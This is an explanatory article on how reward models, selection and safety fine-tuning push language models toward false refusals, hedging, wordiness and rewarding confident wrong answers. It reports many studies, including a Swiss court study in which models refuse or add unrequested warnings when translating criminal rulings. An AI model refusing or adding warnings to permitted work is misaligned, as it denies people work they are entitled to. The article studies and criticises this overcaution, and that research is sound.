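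When the agent reliably hedged its wrong answers and sounded certain about its right ones, participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. In another group, the agent gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 questions. Participants' accuracy fell to 76% during those questions and recovered only to 86% afterwards, although the agent gave no more confident wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, but the result suggests that users lose useful information when a selector filters out honest doubt.

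### Wrong answers that score well

Reward models are much better at recognising refusals than at marking down errors, so they are not cautious in a broader sense. On RM-Bench, where guessing would score 50%, Skywork's model scored 96% on safety, 61% on mathematics and 54% on code. When the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, it scored 28% on mathematics and 31% on code.

Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66, so best-of-N would choose it over the correct answer.

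Judges also overrate some wrong answers. In RewardBench's mathematics test, a judge chooses between a correct solution written by a person and a wrong one written by a model. GPT-4o chose the correct solution 72.5% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 67%. A preference for text written by models may be part of the problem, because GPT-4o did far better at telling correct code from buggy code, scoring 94% to 98% depending on the programming language.

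A user's wrong guess can lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer, even on a question the model would otherwise get right. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model had got right and added a user's wrong guess. The models then preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Attempts to stop reward models favouring long answers can create a bias toward short ones, which can also make wrong answers score higher than right ones. The AllenAI model preferred a right answer to a wrong one of similar length 81% of the time. When a language model rewrote the right answer at nearly three times the length, the figure fell to 56%. A bias toward short answers could favour responses that withhold detail, but the experiment doesn't show that the AllenAI model would prefer an incomplete solution, because the extra text mostly restated a complete one.

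Process reward models can be too lenient or too strict. One accepts 95% of correct steps but rejects only 31% of incorrect ones, while another accepts 52% and rejects 74%. On an even mix of correct and incorrect steps, both would be right 63% of the time, but 58% of the steps the lenient model accepted would be correct, compared with 67% for the strict one. The lenient model is riskier for best-of-N, where drawing more samples can't make up for wrongly accepted answers.

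### Why a refusal might score well when a hedge does not

A reward model can give low scores to expressions of doubt and still favor refusals. The DeBERTa model scored hedged openings very low, but in RewardBench it scored the refusal above the answer on 77% of harmful XSTest prompts and on 99% of the prompts that sought offensive content. It also scored the answer higher on 83% of harmless prompts, so it didn't favor refusals everywhere.

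One hypothesis is that a refusal citing harm can signal that the model is complying with a policy, whereas a hedge signals that it lacks knowledge. Preference data would then train a reward model to value such refusals and penalise hedges. This would also fit Pasch's finding that judges were more lenient than visitors toward ethical refusals but not toward technical ones, which cite a limit of the system.

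None of these studies tested the hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that annotators mostly see refusals after risky requests and hedges after factual questions. A reward model could therefore learn that refusals suit risky requests and plain statements suit factual questions, without associating either with policy or knowledge.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could use the same harmless factual question for every type of response. For "What is the capital of Mauritania?", they could compare four responses of similar length:

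- a plain answer
- the same answer with an admission of doubt
- a refusal that cites a policy
- a refusal that cites a lack of knowledge

If the signal itself matters, the refusal citing policy should score higher than the one citing ignorance, even though they are equally useless and the question is harmless. If reward models have only learned which kind of prompt calls for a refusal, the two should score about the same.

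A second test would use Fein and colleagues' correction, which removes the hedging direction. If hedges and admissions of ignorance share a signal, the correction should raise the score of the refusal that cites ignorance and barely change the score of the one that cites policy. Researchers could also train two reward models from the same starting model, one with safety comparisons and one without. If the hypothesis is right, both should give lower scores to answers that express doubt, but only the model trained with safety comparisons should favour the refusal that cites policy.

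### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates refusals could subtract a penalty from every refusal's score. Suppose that in the Linux example the model gives the refusal (D) 1.6, the answer with warnings (B) 1.5, the vague answer (C) 1.2 and the plain full answer (A) 1.0. A penalty of 1 lowers D to 0.6, so the selector picks B, but A still ranks below both B and C.

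*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, and each is a partial clue to quality. If a developer stops the reward model from rewarding one of them, training can push the generator toward another.

They demonstrated this by training a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and a penalty for length:

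adjusted reward = reward model's score - λ × number of tokens/100

Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 4 or 8, responses became shorter, as intended, and more confident. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, but didn't change on multiple-choice questions. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The experiment used one generator and one reward model, with four training runs at each setting, so the size of the effect could differ with other models or settings.

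Ordinary tests of a reward model can't detect the problem. A typical correction estimates how strongly the score depends on the unwanted feature in a fixed set of responses, and subtracts that amount:

corrected score = score - g × feature

where g is the estimated dependence. If the developer then checks the same set of responses, the dependence on that feature is zero by construction. But a generator trained on the corrected score writes different responses, and in those the features may be related to the score in different ways.

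Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported the evidence needed to show that the correction had worked.

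The correction for hedging needs the same scrutiny. Fein and colleagues tested it on fixed sets of responses and didn't train a generator with it. They did test their separate correction for length in best-of-64 selection, where it raised average accuracy on school mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two generators, using best-of-N or training, and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. A developer correcting for refusals would also need to count vague answers and unnecessary warnings, because the refusal rate could fall just because the selector had switched from D to B.

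## Refusal rates after selection and training

A reward model that favours refusals in a test won't necessarily make an assistant refuse more. It can do so only if the candidates differ from one another or training passes the preference on to the generator. The most direct way to measure the effect of selection is to generate one pool of candidates and have two reward models select from it. Any difference between their selections must then come from the reward models, since the candidates are the same.

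### Two reward models choosing from the same candidates

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, ran such a test for wordiness. They took a reward model built on Mistral 7B and changed only its last step, which combines the network's internal state with a list of weights, w, to produce a score. For features such as length, confidence and flattery, they estimated the direction C in which the internal state moves as the feature gets stronger. The edited weights are

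w' = w - λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C

With λ = 1, the score no longer depends on that direction. A smaller λ removes part of the dependence, and a larger one reverses it.

Two small generators wrote the candidates, and the original and edited reward models chose from the same pools. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each chosen answer was needlessly long.

| Generator and reward model | N=16 | N=64 | N=256 |
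|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B, edited | 55% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited | 57% | 57% | 62% |

Editing the reward model cut the share of wordy answers by 6 to 15 percentage points, and Sonnet 5 rated the chosen answers slightly better in every case. The reward model's preference therefore affected which answers a user would have received.

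The number of candidates mattered much less. Between N=16 and N=256, the original reward model's share of wordy picks rose four points with one generator and not at all with the other. That is closer to the earlier calculation with Gumbel scores, where the share levels off, than to the one with normal scores, where it keeps climbing. But the paper gives no figure for random picks from the same pools, so it can't show how much wordiness the original reward model had added by N=16.

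The researchers also trained both generators with each reward model, using the same prompts and training schedule. Before training, 53% of Qwen's answers were needlessly long. Training with the original reward model raised this to 74%, and training with the edited one raised it to 58%. Llama started at 66% and ended at 70% with the original and 55% with the edited version. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so a four-point difference could be chance, but Qwen's 21-point rise is unlikely to be.

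No published study appears to have run the fixed-pool experiment for refusals of harmless prompts. Refusing isn't among the seven features that this editing method can correct. The method can correct hedging, but the evaluation of the chosen answers didn't measure it. The nearest result concerns rankings on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is also the more elaborate one. Editing raised the Mistral reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons there from 79% to 91%. Some of that gain may come from long refusals of harmless prompts losing their advantage, but the figure combines harmless and harmful prompts.

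Researchers could fill the gap with a fairly inexpensive experiment. They would sample candidate responses to harmless prompts, have several reward models select from the same candidates, and compare the refusal rate among the selected responses with the rate among responses picked at random. They would also need separate results for prompts whose candidates included both refusals and answers.

### Checking one response at a time

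*RISA* (2026) describes a system that inspects a model's response and decides whether to intervene. This is simpler than choosing among many candidates, but the results include refusals of harmless prompts. The table shows results for two models on prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, another test for false refusals.

| Model and test | Refusals before checking | Refusals corrected | Good answers wrongly changed |
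|---|---|---|---|
| First model, OR-Bench | 52 of 200 | 22 | 2 of 148 |
| First model, XSTest | 20 of 100 | 6 | 5 of 80 |
| Second model, OR-Bench | 8 of 200 | 4 | 10 of 192 |
| Second model, XSTest | 2 of 100 | 0 | 12 of 98 |

The system made 28 correct interventions and 7 wrong ones for the first model, but only 4 correct and 22 wrong for the second. The second model refused so few harmless prompts that the checker had little to correct, and it could make mistakes on nearly 300 good answers. A developer who adds a selector to reduce false refusals should first measure how often the generator refuses.

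### Llama 2's two reward models

A developer can also write a preference for caution into the rule that combines scores. For Llama 2, a chat model released in 2023, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model struggled to do both well. Meta's paper on Llama 2 gives a rule for combining the two scores, each between 0 and 1, during reinforcement learning:

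1. If the prompt has a tag marking it as likely to draw an unsafe response, use the safety score.
2. If it has no tag but the response's safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score.
3. Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

Suppose a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.1 and 0.95. If the prompt has no tag, both responses pass the safety threshold and the answer wins on helpfulness. If the prompt has a tag, only safety counts, so the refusal wins even though the answer's safety score is well above the threshold.

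The threshold can produce the same result on an untagged prompt. If the safety model wrongly scores the answer to the Linux question at 0.08 because it contains the word "kill", that score replaces the answer's helpfulness score. The refusal is safe enough to keep its helpfulness score of 0.1, so it ranks higher. Meta used this rule as a training reward, but best-of-N selection with the same rule would favor the same responses.

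Meta also varied the amount of safety data used to tune the model. The resulting models refused at most 0.05% of ordinary requests, but 15% to 27% of harmless requests that looked risky. More safety data generally led to more false refusals. The experiment didn't vary the scoring rule, so it doesn't show how many of the refusals came from the rule.

### Safety fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse more without any selector. In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six open models on 1,000 harmful requests and 915 harmless ones. They measured false refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts and also tested the models on 250 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. A response to a jailbreak counted as safe unless GPT-4o gave it the worst of five harm ratings.

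The last two columns show the researchers' own method, which is meant to increase safety with less damage.

| Model | False refusals: original | False refusals: fine-tuned | Safe on jailbreaks: original | Safe on jailbreaks: fine-tuned | False refusals: UpSafe°C | Safe on jailbreaks: UpSafe°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 20% | 40% | 62% | 18% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 9% | 65% | 78% | 6% | 91% |
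| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 10% | 58% | 71% | 9% | 81% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14% | 32% | 48% | 72% | 26% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7% | 20% | 43% | 65% | 17% | 70% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7% | 14% | 44% | 74% | 14% | 78% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the false refusal rate in all six models, by 3 to 18 points, although nearly half the training requests were harmless. It also made every model more resistant to jailbreaks.

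UpSafe°C copies parts of three layers and trains the copies on harmful requests. A small component called a router then learns to send harmful requests mainly through the copies and harmless ones mainly through the original parts. This made Llama 3.1 8B much safer with no rise in false refusals, but the other five models refused more harmless prompts than before. Developers can adjust the router while the model is in use, but settings that make the model safer also tend to make it refuse more of XSTest's harmless prompts.

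In these results, the models became cautious by learning to imitate fixed responses, without any selection between candidates. If a finished assistant refuses too much, this kind of fine-tuning may be part of the reason, regardless of how its reward model scores refusals.

### Harmless phrases that trigger refusals

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why training on refusals can make models refuse harmless requests. One example is a request for help creating a testimonial video in which actors pretend to be real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can also learn to associate refusing with "Can you help me" or "create a video". The researchers call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

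The same problem could occur with the Linux question. If most training prompts that begin "How do I kill" are paired with refusals, the model may learn to refuse after those words regardless of what the user wants to kill.

To test the idea, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. GPT-4o then wrote three increasingly loose versions of each harmless request. If the model has learned triggers, it should refuse the looser versions less often.

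The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose safety training someone had largely undone. The loss was

α × loss on harmful requests + (1 - α) × loss on harmless requests

With α = 1, the model was trained only on refusals and refused all the stripped requests. This is weak evidence about triggers, because such a model might refuse anything. With α = 0.2, it refused 71% of the stripped requests and 45% of the loosest rewrites, up from 4% and 2% before training. The low initial rates suggest that neither set was especially risky.

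A similar test on Llama 2 is harder to interpret. The trained model refused 67% of the stripped requests and 32% of the loosest rewrites, but the untrained model also refused fewer of the loosest rewrites, 3% compared with 22% of the stripped requests. Some of the difference may be simply because the loose versions sounded less suspicious.

Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for everyday requests with those for the triggers. The requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the similarity caused the refusals.

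### Training on matched harmless prompts

If harmless phrases become triggers, a developer should be able to weaken them by training the model to answer requests that contain the same phrases. Xue and colleagues compared training on 248 matched requests of this kind with training on about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca data set. The table shows results for the Llama 3 model before training, after fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning. The first four rows show refusal rates for harmless prompts, and the last shows the share of harmful prompts the model didn't refuse.

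| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning, general data | Fine-tuning, matched data | Reinforcement learning, general data | Reinforcement learning, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts from JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 17% | 100% | 59% | 98% | 57% |
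| Harmful prompts not refused (HEx-PHI) | 85% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 10% |

The matched data did much better despite being about 90 times smaller. The paper's results mostly contradict its claim that the method reduces refusals below the starting level. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, the trained models refused more than three times as often as the original.

The fine-tuning results also come from an unusually severe setup, in which a model refused 96% of school mathematics problems. Developers would not release such a model, so the benefit of matched data is probably smaller in a normal training run. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss refusals worded differently.

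The reinforcement learning columns are more relevant to selectors, because training favoured the model's responses that a rule had scored highly. With general data, refusals of OR-Bench's hard prompts rose from 17% to 98% but refusals of everyday requests hardly changed, so a developer who tested only everyday requests would have missed nearly all of the increase.

Changing the harmless training prompts then reduced refusals on JailbreakBench from 67% to 18% under the same kind of reward, but the model also refused fewer of the harmful prompts. A selector's effect on refusals thus depends heavily on the prompts it scores during training.

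### Rewards that include helpfulness

Scoring answers only on safety tends to favour refusals. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, score the safety of an answer as 1 minus the highest harm score from a moderation tool. A bare refusal contains nothing harmful, so it scores close to 1. To stop the model from refusing everything, they also train it on harmless prompts with a separate helpfulness reward, the average of a reward model's score and a judge's.

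Their main idea is to reward the model for two things on harmful prompts: exploring harmful interpretations, up to a limit, in the reasoning it writes before answering, and giving a safe final answer. They hope that considering what a harmful reading would involve will make the model better at recognising harmless ones.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts. A version trained without the reasoning reward scored 0.892. A third version, which applied the combined reward to the reasoning and answer together, scored 0.910. All three used the same helpfulness reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much that reward reduced false refusals.

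The combined measure also makes overcautious models look better than they are. It squares the safety and compliance rates, averages the squares and takes the square root. A model that refused everything would score 1 for safety, 0 for compliance and 0.71 overall. An ordinary average would give it 0.5.

Rewarding helpfulness doesn't guarantee helpful answers. In an early experiment, the reasoning on harmful prompts became increasingly harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful, even though the reward included helpfulness. Applying separate rewards to the reasoning and the answer largely solved the problem.

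OpenAI has tried two other approaches. One, described in a 2024 paper, uses rule-based rewards, which replace a general judgement of safety with statements that a language model can check, such as whether a response apologises or lectures the user. The developer specifies how the model should respond to each kind of request, so the reward can penalise a refusal where the policy calls for an answer. In the paper, this method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

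For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training. It multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score:

reward = safety × helpfulness

Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness. A full but dangerous answer scores 0 and 0.9, and a general answer without the dangerous details scores 1 and 0.6. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.1, 0 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. Under Llama 2's rule for tagged prompts, the refusal and the general answer would tie, since both score 1 for safety.

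OpenAI found that the method made models both safer and more helpful on requests that could have harmful or harmless uses. But a model trained this way may answer requests it used to refuse while still withholding detail. That could be an improvement for the user, though the drop in the refusal rate would make it look larger than it is.

### A reward model that learned from users' complaints

Developers can also change what a reward model learns about refusals by correcting its training labels. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 186,000 responses from real conversations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rated the user's satisfaction with each response from 1 to 4, based on the user's next message. In a sample of these follow-up messages, 1% contained explicit praise and 17% contained negative feedback.

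Users also complained when the model had been right to refuse. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to find these complaints and correct 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. The table shows the smaller reward model's RM-Bench results with and without this correction.

| Training labels | Harmful prompts: refusal preferred | Harmless prompts: answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Users' complaints taken at face value | 28.5% | 97.0% |
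| 572 labels corrected | 90.4% | 72.0% |

Like the reward models trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the uncorrected model favoured answers to both harmful and harmless prompts. The correction fixed most of the errors on harmful prompts, but the corrected model preferred the refusal on 28% of the harmless ones. Peng and colleagues present the correction as an improvement, and it does improve the average result across the two kinds of prompt, but a developer worried about false refusals might disagree.

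In these 572 cases, the researchers replaced the users' view with that of gpt-oss-120b, which has itself had safety training. Two sets of labels that agree 99.7% of the time can produce reward models with opposite leanings, which suggests that overall agreement between a judge and users is a poor guide to what a reward model will learn from the judge.

These are rankings of prepared responses, so they don't show how often a generator trained with either reward model would refuse.

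### How benchmarks count false refusals

XSTest uses handwritten prompts, while OR-Bench uses about 80,000 automatically generated harmless prompts. Both include unsafe prompts as well. OR-Bench also has a hard subset that strong models still had trouble with.

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* that choosing prompts for the hard subset by whether certain models refuse them makes the results depend on those models. Models similar to the ones used for selection may do unusually well or badly simply because of that similarity. A refusal rate of 57% on the hard subset also does not show how often a model refuses ordinary users.

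Some smaller models still fall short on XSTest, although Wuhrmann and colleagues consider it largely solved by current models. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), small open models answered 79% to 95% of the XSTest prompts they should have answered, and 70% to 89% of the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench.

The same paper gives a reason a developer might want a selector to favour some refusals. Qwen2.5-7B refused 86% of XSTest's unsafe prompts when it always picked the most likely next word, but 82% with the random sampling that best-of-N relies on. Its false refusals stayed at about 6%. A selector that recognised harmful prompts could restore the justified refusals that sampling lost.

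*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested one kind of technical refusal, a category that neither XSTest nor OR-Bench is designed to measure. It introduced flaws into questions and the documents that models had to answer from. Some flaws were small enough that a competent model should still have answered. GPT-4o wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions, though it missed only 4% of the cases where it should have refused. A model could therefore do well on XSTest and still be far too cautious when answering questions about a document.

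Most of these figures come from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. They show that training can greatly change the rate of false refusals, but the leading commercial models would need to be measured separately.

### Translating and summarising criminal cases

Wuhrmann and colleagues studied a setting where nearly every refusal is a mistake. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe sexual and violent offences in detail, and the models sometimes add warnings or refuse to process the rulings.

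The researchers chose 100 passages from public rulings for the severity of their content, without considering whether models refused them. Most described sexual offences or the abuse of minors. The researchers turned these into 5,200 prompts by using French, German, Italian and English versions and varying the combination of instruction and output languages. They ran each prompt three times on five open models like those the court uses. Three judge models labelled the outputs by majority vote.

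| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to a summary | Added a warning to a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma would score nearly perfectly on a test that counted only refusals, but it added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. A warning may be a minor annoyance in a chat, but in a translated court document it adds text that the original doesn't contain, and staff may see it as an attempt to influence how they view the case.

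Language had a large effect. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German. Content alone can't explain the difference, because each passage appeared in every language. Llama and GPT-OSS, the two models that refused regularly, also did so more often when the instruction was in the language of the original passage. The researchers suspect that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages.

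Running each prompt three times showed that about 27% of the variation in refusals and warnings came from random sampling, and the rest from stable differences between prompts. Choosing among several drafts would therefore probably help with only some of the passages.

A one-sentence instruction saying that the model was working for the court cut the refusal rate by about half. Half of the prompts in the sample had previously drawn a refusal or warning from Llama. A longer instruction that explicitly permitted sensitive content mainly reduced warnings.

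### Finding the source of a refusal

The court study's main results came from models without any such background instructions, so those instructions can't explain the refusals. GPT-OSS may refuse because of its fine-tuning examples, because a reward model scored refusals highly during training, or because of the prompts on which that reward model was used. Measuring the finished model's refusal rate can't distinguish between these causes.

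Comparing models doesn't solve the problem, since they differ in all these respects at once. Qwen3 refused none of the court's passages, but this could be because its developers used a less cautious selector, different fine-tuning data, or less safety data overall.

A developer could look for the cause of refusals by saving a copy of the model after each stage of training and giving every copy the same harmless prompts. If refusals rise during fine-tuning and stay level afterwards, the reward model probably isn't the cause. If they rise during reinforcement learning, the developer could repeat that stage from the same starting point with a different reward model, as Liu, Miao and colleagues did for wordiness.
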